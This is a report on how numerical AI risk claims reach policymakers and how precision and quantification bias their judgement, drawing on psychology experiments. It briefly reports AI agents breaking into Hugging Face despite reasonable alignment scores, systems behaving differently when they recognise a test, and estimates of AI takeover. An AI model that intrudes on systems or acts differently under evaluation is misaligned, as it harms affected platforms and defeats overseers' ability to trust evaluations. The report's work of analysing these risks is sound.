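# How quantitative safety claims shape what policymakers believe about AI risk

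## The numbers policymakers are given about AI risk

Artificial intelligence can cause harm when people misuse it, when it malfunctions, or when its spread changes an economy or a society for the worse. Ministers, legislators and their staff have to decide what to do about these risks, but few of them can test an AI system themselves, so they rely on what companies, researchers and government institutes tell them. Much of this information comes as quantitative safety claims, which are number-based statements about the safety or danger of an AI system or of AI in general.

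Policymakers tend to receive numbers about AI risk before the evidence is settled. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Officials therefore have to use figures that the people who produced them consider provisional.

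### Four kinds of number

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and its result is an evaluation score. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Companies evaluate their own models before release, and government institutes, universities and independent testing groups also run evaluations. Regulators have come to rely on the results. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), the European Union's AI Act and the testing programme of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) both depend to some degree on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) being valid measures of ability.

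Researchers estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by asking experts how likely they think one is, because there is no record of how often AI has caused one. Each answer is a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, held over three rounds in late 2025, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Those who rated the risk from dangerous AI capabilities put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21.5% on average, assuming governments and companies add no new precautions. Catastrophe here means an outcome such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

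A risk model breaks a path to harm into steps, puts a number on each and combines them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models of cyberattacks. Each combines an AI system's performance on tests of hacking skill with estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. The output is an expected loss in dollars per year. The work is partly meant to help policymakers set limits on risk, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

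The remaining kind of number is the threshold, at which some duty begins. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model counts by default as a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies also set their own thresholds, often in words rather than figures. They promise certain safeguards if an evaluation shows that a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents containing such promises. Unlike a score or a probability, a threshold is a choice. It may reflect a judgment about where danger starts, or only what regulators could easily measure, and a reader cannot tell which from the figure alone.

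### How the numbers reach officials

The most formal route by which these numbers reach policymakers is the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It compiles evaluation results and other findings from elsewhere, and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations reviews the drafts. The 2026 edition added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies expert prediction, and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, to give policymakers a better idea of the range of possible outcomes. It opens with forewords from a British and an Indian minister. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, warns of "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps", which shows that the caveats sometimes reach ministers along with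 the figures.

Research also reaches US policymakers through public comments. A federal agency planning a rule usually has to invite and consider written comments, which anyone may send. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) traced the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Of the citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed when the comment was sent. Businesses cited less evidence than universities, government bodies or civil society groups did in comments of the same length. Self-citation was common, and 38 commenters accounted for more than half of it.

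It is hard to say how much any of this sways an agency. Tran and colleagues counted sources, not the figures in them, and their data cannot show whether officials read or believed a cited paper. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Legislators often hear estimates of AI risk directly from individuals. On 5 October 2026, three former researchers from leading AI companies testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that one of them, Alex Turner, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, cast doubt on evaluation scores. He told the council that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform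 for sharing AI models, had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which test whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended. Gioino adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk is.

Some of the most effective warnings carry no number. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. The posts quoted in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) give no probabilities, yet dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. But the senior minority-party member of one committee told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker favoured a select committee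 on AI partly because it would spare other members' staff the work of learning the subject. These are a reporter's accounts of what a few politicians said, and they don't show how members would have responded to a probability instead of "could".

### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Precision is how finely someone states a number, and accuracy is how close that number is to the truth. Suppose you ask two friends how long the drive to the airport takes. One says 47 minutes and the other says about an hour. If the drive takes 58 minutes, the first answer is more precise but less accurate, because it is off by 11 minutes and the second is off by two.

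If the first friend had no grounds for choosing 47 over 45 or 50, the answer was also falsely precise, meaning that the number was more exact than the evidence allowed. Whether a figure is falsely precise can depend on what the reader takes it to describe. A figure of 21.5% is sound as the average of a panel of experts' answers, since anyone can redo the arithmetic, but it is falsely precise as the chance of a catastrophe, because the experts know nothing that could distinguish 21.5% from 20% or 25%. Saeri and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote, describing their values as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

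Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes a track record, because one day's weather cannot show whether 70% was right. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is well calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. An AI takeover either happens or it does not, so there is no run of similar cases for checking Turner's one in three. An expert's record on other questions can offer some reassurance, provided that skill at those questions carries over to this one.

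### Chance, ignorance and what an interval covers

The same number may express different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Most people would put the chance of heads at one half both before a coin is tossed and after it has landed, hidden under a hand. Their uncertainty is aleatoric before the toss and epistemic afterwards, because the result is then fixed but they don't know it.

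van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, use the covered coin to show how ignorance piles up. You are unsure of the fact, heads or tails. You may be a little unsure of the number too, since a real coin is not exactly balanced, and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly comes up heads only about 20% of the time. And if the person who handed you the coin is a trickster, it may have two heads, in which case the whole way of reasoning that led to one half is wrong. How far to trust the coin depends on evidence about the situation that, as van der Bles and colleagues remark, does not readily reduce to a number.

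When that last sort of doubt dominates, the uncertainty is deep: experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. Forecasts of harm from AI combine all these sorts of doubt. Whether a particular employee clicks on a particular fraudulent email is close to chance, but researchers could measure the share of employees who click. Specialists do not share a model of how people might lose control of AI systems much more capable than today's, and the list of possible outcomes may leave out the most important one.

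Authors often put a range around an estimate to show how uncertain it is. The most familiar is the 95% confidence interval. Say an AI system solves 60 of 100 test tasks. The usual approximation gives

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10,

or roughly 50% to 70%. The 95% describes the method. If testers drew a fresh 100 tasks from the same pool over and over, and worked out an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the system's true success rate on the pool. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this is a property of the long run of intervals and not of any one of them, and that it holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct.

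The interval covers sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of tasks. It does not account for errors in the statistical model. If many of the tasks are near copies of one another, the test contains much less information than 100 separate tasks would, and the interval should be wider. It also does not account for a test that measures the wrong thing, for example because the tasks barely resemble what a real attacker does, or because the system behaves differently when it recognises the test. With 10,000 tasks the interval would narrow to between 59% and 61%, but both problems would be as large as before.

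Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% also has a 95% interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%. They computed it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the panel's answers and measuring how much the average varies. The interval reflects which experts happened to be on the panel, and doesn't account for the possibility that the entire profession is mistaken. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to their definitions of severity could push some risks across the 10% line they use for comparison. The error bars on Murray and colleagues' charts instead span the middle half of the outcomes their models generate, and reflect how unsure the estimators were.

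Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that even trained readers often misread a confidence interval as the range in which the true value probably lies. The participants included students, researchers, doctors and statisticians. The review excluded studies of laypeople and did not single out government officials. Legislative aides are unlikely to do better than methods instructors, though the review cannot settle this.

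### Two errors a reader can make

Policymakers can accept a number too readily, for example by taking 21.5% as the chance of catastrophe and planning on that basis. They can also overestimate how much the people who produced the number understand.

A reader can put too much trust in an estimate without overrating the method behind it, or the reverse. An aide might think 21.5% absurdly high and halve it, yet still believe that AI researchers have a working method for estimating such things. Another might know that the experts are largely guessing and still give their average too much weight in a budget. Van der Bles and colleagues draw a related distinction between direct uncertainty, about the fact or number itself, and indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the underlying knowledge. Giving a range around the estimate helps guard against too much trust in the number. To avoid overrating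 the method, the reader also needs to know how good the evidence is, and that information is easily lost between the analyst and the minister.

Van der Bles and colleagues give a notorious example of caveats being lost. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that helped make the case for war. The secret assessments behind it had warned that the intelligence was limited. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, later found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier had left out those warnings or failed to make them clear enough. The missing caveats were in words rather than numbers and did not concern AI, but without them readers could not tell how limited the intelligence was.

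The second error, overrating how well the field understands AI risk, is the main concern here because it persists after the estimate is replaced. Someone who trusted an old estimate can switch to a better one, but if they overrate the field's understanding, they will trust the new estimate for the same bad reason. They may also defer to the same experts on questions the estimate didn't cover, such as whether a safeguard works or how long a government can safely wait to act. A low probability or a clean test result can also cause this error, by persuading a minister that somebody has the problem under control. Hardly anyone has tested how officials read AI risk figures, so the evidence on how often they make this mistake comes mostly from other readers and other topics.

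## Why precise numbers make a speaker seem confident and expert

A legislator who reads that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 21.5% may infer that the experts had grounds for the extra digits, since people who were only guessing would have said "about one in five". Listeners make this sort of inference in ordinary conversation, and it is often correct. It misleads when the digits come from something other than knowledge, such as averaging a panel's guesses, because the reader then overrates how well the field understands the risk.

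### What listeners infer from extra digits

According to the philosopher Paul Grice, people in cooperative conversation follow unspoken rules. They say only what they know to be true, and they give as much detail as the listener needs but no more. Listeners count on these rules, so they read meaning into the level of detail. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 45 people about two reports of a marathon. One gave the winner's time as 2 hours 48 minutes, the other as 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Of these people, 82% thought the more detailed report was more likely to mean that the runner-up had finished close behind. Few people would bother with hundredths of a second if the winner had been minutes ahead.

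In 1995 the psychologists Yaniv and Foster called the coarseness of an estimate its "graininess". A coarse estimate is more likely to be right but less informative, so a speaker who is unsure has a reason to give one. Zhang and Schwarz cite this work among the evidence that people use finer units, such as "12 months" instead of "one year", when they are confident. In experiments published in 2012, they found that a length of time seemed more precise and more reliable to listeners as 120 minutes than as 2 hours, and had more influence on their choices.

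A precise number might also influence people without their inferring anything about the speaker. Janiszewski and Uy proposed in 2008 that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale. Someone who starts from $30 might adjust their estimate in whole dollars, while someone who starts from $29.75 might adjust in 25-cent steps, so the same number of steps would leave the second person closer to the starting price.

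Zhang and Schwarz tested the two explanations against each other by telling 112 online participants that a DVD drive sold for either $30 or $29.75 and asking what retailers pay for it. When the price came from a retailer, people estimated the cost at $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. When participants were told that a computer program had averaged the prices at three shops, their estimates were $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, which is no real difference. A finer mental scale should have affected the estimates in both cases, so it mattered whether a person had chosen the number.

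The detail also has to be relevant to the question. In another experiment, mostly with students, some participants learned that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting made 50.2% of his shots, and others learned that he made 50%. Those given the precise figure guessed 47.3% for the player ranked eighth, while the others guessed 41.0%. Precision made no reliable difference to guesses about the player ranked 108th. Each group in these experiments had only about 25 people, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

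AI evaluation scores also come from a computer. By this logic, a reader who thinks of a 77% test result as a program's output should infer nothing about the testers from the second digit. But policymakers usually read the score in a sentence written by someone who decided how many digits to keep. The DVD drive experiment does not settle whether a score in a ministerial briefing is more like a computer's output or a person's statement.

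### How far precision tracks knowledge

Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, imagine two people estimating the height of Mount Everest, which the paper gives as 8,844.43 metres. One says 9 kilometres and the other says 8,925 metres. The precise answer is closer, but anyone who takes it at face value expects it to be right to within half a metre, and it is off by about 80 metres. Rounding implies a range around the estimate, so the rounded answer implies only that the mountain is between 8.5 and 9.5 kilometres high, which is true.

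Welsh and colleagues tested whether people round more when they know less. They had 40 students and members of the public read 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number, and then quizzed them on 20. They measured precision by counting the zeros at the end of each answer. A person's more precise answers tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People also tended to be more confident in their more precise answers (0.42). Precision carried some information that confidence ratings did not. Listeners are therefore partly right to treat a precise number as a sign of knowledge.

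However, these correlations compare each person's answers with one another. They show that a speaker's exact answers tend to be slightly more accurate than the same speaker's rounded ones. Policymakers more often have to decide whether a precise stranger knows more than a vague one, and the experiment suggests that the precise stranger knows less. Seven of the 40 participants gave every answer to the last digit. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these participants typed more or less random final digits when they didn't know the correct ones. Seven people is a small sample, but a randomly chosen member of the larger group would be more accurate than one of the seven about 95% of the time.

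Welsh and colleagues found a weak link between precision and accuracy, but their participants had read the correct answers shortly before the quiz. No one can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe, so an expert's precise estimate of it may be no more accurate than a round one.

In corporate finance, professionals sometimes give precise forecasts even when the outlook is uncertain. *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts* (2023) finds a U-shaped relation between how often company managers forecast earnings as a single figure and how much outside analysts disagree. Managers often give single figures when analysts largely agree and also when they disagree widely. An investor who took a single figure as a sign that the company could predict its earnings well would be wrong in many of the most uncertain periods.

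### From precision to confidence, and from confidence to expertise

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer published two experiments in 2014 that directly tested whether precise speakers seem confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013) describes one in which 187 undergraduates read other people's answers to ten questions. Some answers were exact, like "2,611 miles", and others were rounded, like "2,600 miles". The students judged the people who gave more significant digits to be more confident.

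In the other experiment, 163 paid participants played a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They guessed the prices of items with help from audience suggestions, such as $60 or $63, and then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given precise figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* also describes both experiments. Both accounts support the direction of the finding, but neither gives the size of the effects.

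The students rated confidence and the players chose advisers, but neither is the same as judging someone to be an expert. A player might pick the person who said $63 because she seems to know prices, or only because an exact suggestion is easier to use.

Other researchers have measured something closer to perceived expertise. *Context, precision, and social perception* (Beltrama, Solt and Burnett, 2022) reviews studies in which exact figures made a company look more competent and a speaker seem more articulate, intelligent and educated. The same speakers also came across as annoying, pedantic and uptight. *Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others* summarises research finding that negotiators who make precise offers seem better informed and get counteroffers closer to the amount they named. Beltrama and colleagues also cite Welsh and colleagues' quiz as evidence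 about how accurate precise speakers seem, but the quiz measured how accurate people actually were, and no listeners judged them.

Beltrama and colleagues ran experiments comparing "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" and "about fifty minutes" in several settings. In one, a character testifies in court about local trains, and in another, a character tries to persuade a town council member to propose a bill. The setting somewhat changed people's impressions of the speaker. Beltrama and colleagues had expected precision to help most where a speaker's knowledge is at issue, as in testimony or persuasion. Policymakers hear about AI risk mostly in such settings.

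Precision can also suggest expertise by making a speaker seem confident. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found that people prefer an adviser who gives more extreme probabilities. They explain this by a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested the heuristic on pairs of people who had to agree on an answer when only one of them had strong evidence. It worked about as well when the pairs typed to each other as when they met, so it doesn't depend on tone of voice or facial expression. Officials who know an expert only through a written report could therefore use it too.

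Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out that in many earlier experiments the more confident advisers were more accurate, so people may have been rational to follow them. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on verbal and numerical estimates, reports, citing their work, that confidence works against an adviser once listeners can check the answers. Listeners can't check a probability of AI catastrophe this way, so an expert who states a badly wrong one in 2026 can keep whatever credibility it brought for years.

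### Numbers against words

Any percentage is more precise than a word such as "unlikely". If precision always made speakers more credible, forecasters who use numbers should seem more credible than those who use words.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this on 258 American and Canadian adults, who imagined consulting a financial adviser about a fictional company. Depending on the group, the adviser said a large rise in the share price was "unlikely" or "likely", or had about a 20% or 70% chance. Participants then learned what had happened to the shares and their own money, and judged how accurate the adviser had been, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future.

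Numbers had no overall advantage over words. When the adviser had given the shares a low chance of rising and they rose anyway, "20%" hurt the adviser's credibility less than "unlikely" did, by nearly one standard deviation. When the shares fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" got more credit than the one who had said "20%", by 0.8 standard deviations. For high forecasts, the format made no difference.

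Collins and Mandel attribute the pattern to what each phrase makes the listener think about. "Unlikely" draws attention to the shares not rising, so it sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" keeps a possible rise in view, so it sounds less like a recommendation. The adviser who used the word had in effect taken a side, and so gained more from being right and lost more from being wrong. In a second experiment, participants found words clearer about what the adviser recommended and numbers clearer about the probability. Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should give forecasts in numbers and state their advice separately, with reasons.

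Someone hearing an AI forecast has to judge the expert before anyone knows the outcome. Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked for ratings at that stage in the earlier experiments that Collins and Mandel set out to replicate, and found no significant difference in credibility between forecasters who used numbers and those who used words. Collins and Mandel doubt that such early ratings mean much, because the participants had almost no information to base them on. But nothing in this work suggests that Alex Turner's "roughly one in three" made him more credible to the New York City Council than a phrase like "quite possible" would have. Most of the evidence that numbers impress people comes from comparing exact numbers with round ones.

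### When precision fails or backfires

In their 2012 experiments, Zhang and Schwarz found that precision had no effect when the speaker seemed untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent on the subject. A legislator who suspects an AI company of playing down its risks may therefore find its safety report no more convincing for using precise figures. Policymakers are least protected from the effect of precision when the figures come from the sources they trust most, such as independent academics and government institutes.

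Too much precision can also make an estimate less believable. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* tested medical risk estimates with different numbers of decimal places on more than 3,000 people. Whole numbers scored highest for believability, at 4.35 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.24 for one decimal place. People who saw more decimals also thought the risk slightly larger. Both effects were tiny, but they run against the idea that every extra digit adds authority. The estimates came from a computer, and Zhang and Schwarz's results suggest that extra digits should not add credibility in that case. Ease of reading may also matter, since people process round numbers faster and tend to like what they process easily, according to research cited in *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*.

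Some listeners expect the precision of a forecast to match how predictable the subject is, so a speaker who gives a single figure for something nobody can calculate loses credibility. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes this idea, which Budescu and Wallsten call the congruence principle. In *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) asked 299 online participants to compare an adviser who predicted that an investment would grow to $6,000 with one who predicted $5,000 to $7,000. The more people thought of the return as random, the more they favoured the range, and the more they thought of it as knowable, the more they favoured the single figure. The pattern also appeared for builders' bids and climate projections, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43.

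If the same holds for AI, officials who believe that specialists could work out the chance of a catastrophe will be the most impressed by a single figure, and they are also the most likely to overrate the field already. But Rude and colleagues' correlations do not show that the belief causes the preference for a single figure.

Experience with forecasts may make people less swayed by precise numbers. In a survey for *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts*, sophisticated investors overwhelmingly found an earnings range more informative and more credible than a single figure. These investors use earnings forecasts in their work and find out within months whether each one was right.

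How people interpret confidence also seems to depend on whether they question their first impressions. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, sorted people by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers more expert, unless the situation justified near-certainty. Advisers whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next also seemed more expert.

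Palmeira and Heath's study doesn't show that analytical officials are immune to precise numbers. It varied how confident the advisers said they were, not how many digits they used, and its topics were finance, products and sport. Price and Stone, by contrast, found that people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were more drawn to the extreme adviser. Both findings could be true, because enjoying hard thinking and doubting your first answer are different traits.

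Authors can seem confident even when they don't claim to be certain. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, ran nine studies with 2,784 people and found that plain statements often seem more credible than ones whose speakers call them certain. In one study, a man in a pub says that a town is 50 miles away, and another says he is certain that a different town is 50 miles away. Most participants (58%) thought the man who didn't mention certainty was more confident. People also assumed that plain statements were based more on evidence, whereas claims of certainty suggested personal judgment. A plain "21.5%" may therefore seem better supported than the same figure from an expert who claims to be certain of it.

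### Persuaders who prefer words

*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, found that people with a reason to persuade chose words over numbers more often than people with a reason to inform. We would expect the reverse if numbers make speakers seem knowledgeable. In the experiment, 145 social science researchers were asked to tell government policymakers how large an effect a real study had found, such as a letter raising enrolment in health insurance by 1.2 percentage points. Each researcher prepared one message with a number and another with a word such as "substantial", and said which they would rather send. Those who stood to earn a bonus if the policymaker guessed correctly chose words 13% of the time, compared with 41% for those who were more likely to earn a bonus if the policymaker guessed high.

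Thaler and colleagues attribute the greater exaggeration in words than in numbers to plausible deniability. Someone who knows that the chance of an event is 57% would be lying if they said 66%, but they can call it "probable" without saying anything false, even if the listener hears 66%. Most of the researchers with a reason to exaggerate kept their numbers close to the truth. On average, their numbers were 13% higher than those of researchers rewarded for accuracy, while their words, which a separate group of researchers translated into numbers, were 49% higher.

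The exaggeration swayed the 66 policymakers, mostly civil servants from five countries, who guessed effects 22% larger when their researcher had a reason to persuade them. They had volunteered through a university's policymaker panel, so they were probably friendlier to research than most officials. The sample was too small to show clearly whether words misled them more than numbers did.

In an experiment with 1,000 members of the public, senders told receivers the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, either in words or as a number. When the sender had a reason to mislead, receivers' guesses were off by an average of 26 percentage points after a message in words and 13 after a number. Telling receivers what the sender stood to gain barely helped. Among receivers, 72% rated a numerical message "very informative", compared with 17% for a message in words. That preference was justified,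 because their guesses were more accurate after a number whatever the sender's motive.

In another part of that experiment, senders chose between giving a single number and giving a range ten points wide. Those with a reason to mislead chose the range about 30 percentage points more often than those with a reason to be accurate. For example, if the real figure is 57%, "between 55 and 65 percent" is true but leads the listener to estimate too high. So a range doesn't by itself show that a speaker is being candid, though it may be the most honest way to report an estimate.

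In both experiments the sender knew the right answer, so exaggerating a number meant lying, and most people avoided it. A company that has just run an evaluation similarly knows the score. If the score is awkward, calling a dangerous ability "limited" is easier to defend than publishing a false figure. Unlike Thaler and colleagues' senders, the company can also choose the most flattering of several true numbers.

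Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so an expert who wants to alarm or reassure a minister can say 50% or 5% without contradicting any established fact. Most senders gave honest numbers because they were reluctant to lie, but that reluctance may do little to restrain the expert. The minister may still give the figure the extra trust that people gave numbers when senders knew the truth.

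## When only some things are counted

Readers respond to whether something is quantified, meaning described with a number instead of words or a picture, as well as to how precise the number is. Suppose a briefing gives an AI system's test score as 77% and calls its safeguards "moderately strong". Rounding the score to "about 80%" would make it less precise, but the reader would still have a number for the system's ability and only words for its safeguards.

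When only some attributes of the options are given as numbers, people tend to pick the option that is better on those attributes. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, call this quantification fixation. They ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Twenty showed the effect, and the other tested a possible explanation for it.

### Hotels, employees and parks

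In one experiment, 1,000 online participants chose between two hotels. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had three stars, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had five. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as star icons. Everyone knew the range of possible prices and ratings, so they could work out what each symbol was worth. Of those who saw numeric ratings, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with only 33.0% of those who saw numeric prices.

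In other experiments, Chang and colleagues replaced the icons with letter grades, words or bar graphs to rule out the possibility that $400 simply looks further from $100 than four symbols look from one. In one, participants choosing a conference venue had a key that gave the number for every word, such as 5 for "excellent". Even so, 78.0% chose the better-connected venue when connectedness was given as a number, compared with 60.8% when sustainability was.

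Another experiment suggests that mixing numbers with words causes the distortion, rather than numbers as such. Participants had to promote one of two software engineers, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay at the firm. When both likelihoods were given as numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer more likely to advance, which was not reliably different from the 32.7% who did so when both were given in words. The share rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancement was given as a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying was.

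The effect can cost people money. In a hiring task, participants earned a bonus based on how well their chosen worker had done in a trivia game. They saw the worker's scores in two other games, one of which was a better guide to trivia skill. Those who saw the worse guide as a number earned 6% less.

### Why numbers win comparisons

Chang and colleagues' main explanation is comparison fluency, meaning how easy it is, and feels, to judge the difference between two things. Readers can subtract 80% from 95% directly, but comparing "a very good chance" with "almost certain" takes an extra step, even with a key that defines the phrases.

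If this is right, numbers that are hard to compare should influence people's choices less. To test this, Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a neighbourhood park. One scored higher on community benefit and the other on efficiency. Participants saw one attribute as a number and the other as a bar graph. Some saw scores that were easy to compare, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions as 51/68 and 23/92. The table gives the share who chose the park with the greater community benefit.

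| Scores | Benefit as a number | Efficiency as a number |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (75/100, 25/100) | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Awkward (51/68, 23/92) | 72.7% | 78.4% |

Giving the benefit as a number made people 9.1 percentage points more likely to choose the more beneficial park when the scores were easy, but 5.7 points less likely when the scores were awkward. With awkward scores, the attribute shown as a bar graph therefore had more influence on people's choices.

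A rival explanation is that people assume cost must matter if someone took the trouble to measure it. Chang and colleagues asked 500 people whether cost or travel time was more important in choosing a restaurant. Among those who saw cost as a number, 72.4% said cost, compared with 76.4% of those who saw travel time as a number. In a separate experiment with the same restaurants, changing which of the two was shown as a number had shifted people's choices by about 26 percentage points. The importance test could have missed a shift of less than about 10 points, and people don't always know how they weigh things. But if the assumption were strong enough to explain the choices, it should have affected the answers.

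The effect persisted when the numbers were ranges, such as a grade of 93 to 97% or a price of $25 to $45, so precision does not explain it either. Someone who has learned to distrust extra digits may therefore still favour whatever has a number. Thinking for longer may not help much, because the *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* describe an experiment in which the effect persisted despite a forced ten-second delay. Chang and colleagues leave open whether people also trust numbers more than words.

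In an experiment with 602 adults chosen to resemble the US population, participants decided which of two charities would receive a real dollar. They chose the charity with the better financial score 56.0% of the time when that score was given as a number, and 25.9% of the time when the workplace culture score was given as a number instead. Scores on a short maths test made no reliable difference to the size of this gap, but it widened by about 10 percentage points for each extra point on a six-point scale of how comfortable people felt with numbers. This fits the idea of comparison fluency, in which people who find numbers easy to use rely on them more, and others rely more on the words and pictures.

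### What carries over to officials

Most participants were online workers paid about 32 cents for a two-minute task. The rest were visitors to university laboratories and other members of the public. Chang and colleagues did not study officials, who have advisers, more time and opponents eager to point out what a proposal ignores. But officials who handle budgets are probably more comfortable with numbers than most people, and in the charity experiment the effect was larger among people who were more comfortable with numbers.

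The finding applies best to trade-offs, such as choosing between a cheap regulation with uncertain benefits and an expensive one with clearer benefits. It applies less to a minister deciding whether to believe a single probability of catastrophe. The experiments measured what people chose, not how well they thought anyone understood the subject. They therefore show that a number can gain too much weight in a decision, but not that it leads people to overrate the experts behind it.

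In the experiments, the words and pictures also contained the same information as the numbers they replaced. But in AI policy, things often lack a number because nobody can measure them well. An official who gives less weight to a vague warning than to a measured cost may be responding sensibly to weaker evidence, but it is a mistake to treat something as small because nobody has measured it.

### A proposal to limit AI by perplexity

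In late 2026, two leading AI companies disagreed in public about which number, if any, should limit AI development. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

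loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens, and a loss of about 1.39. Lower values mean better prediction. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

Pachocki published this figure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI code kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

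The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central paragraph. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. A legislator who saw only that range, given to two decimal places, might think OpenAI had worked out where the danger starts.

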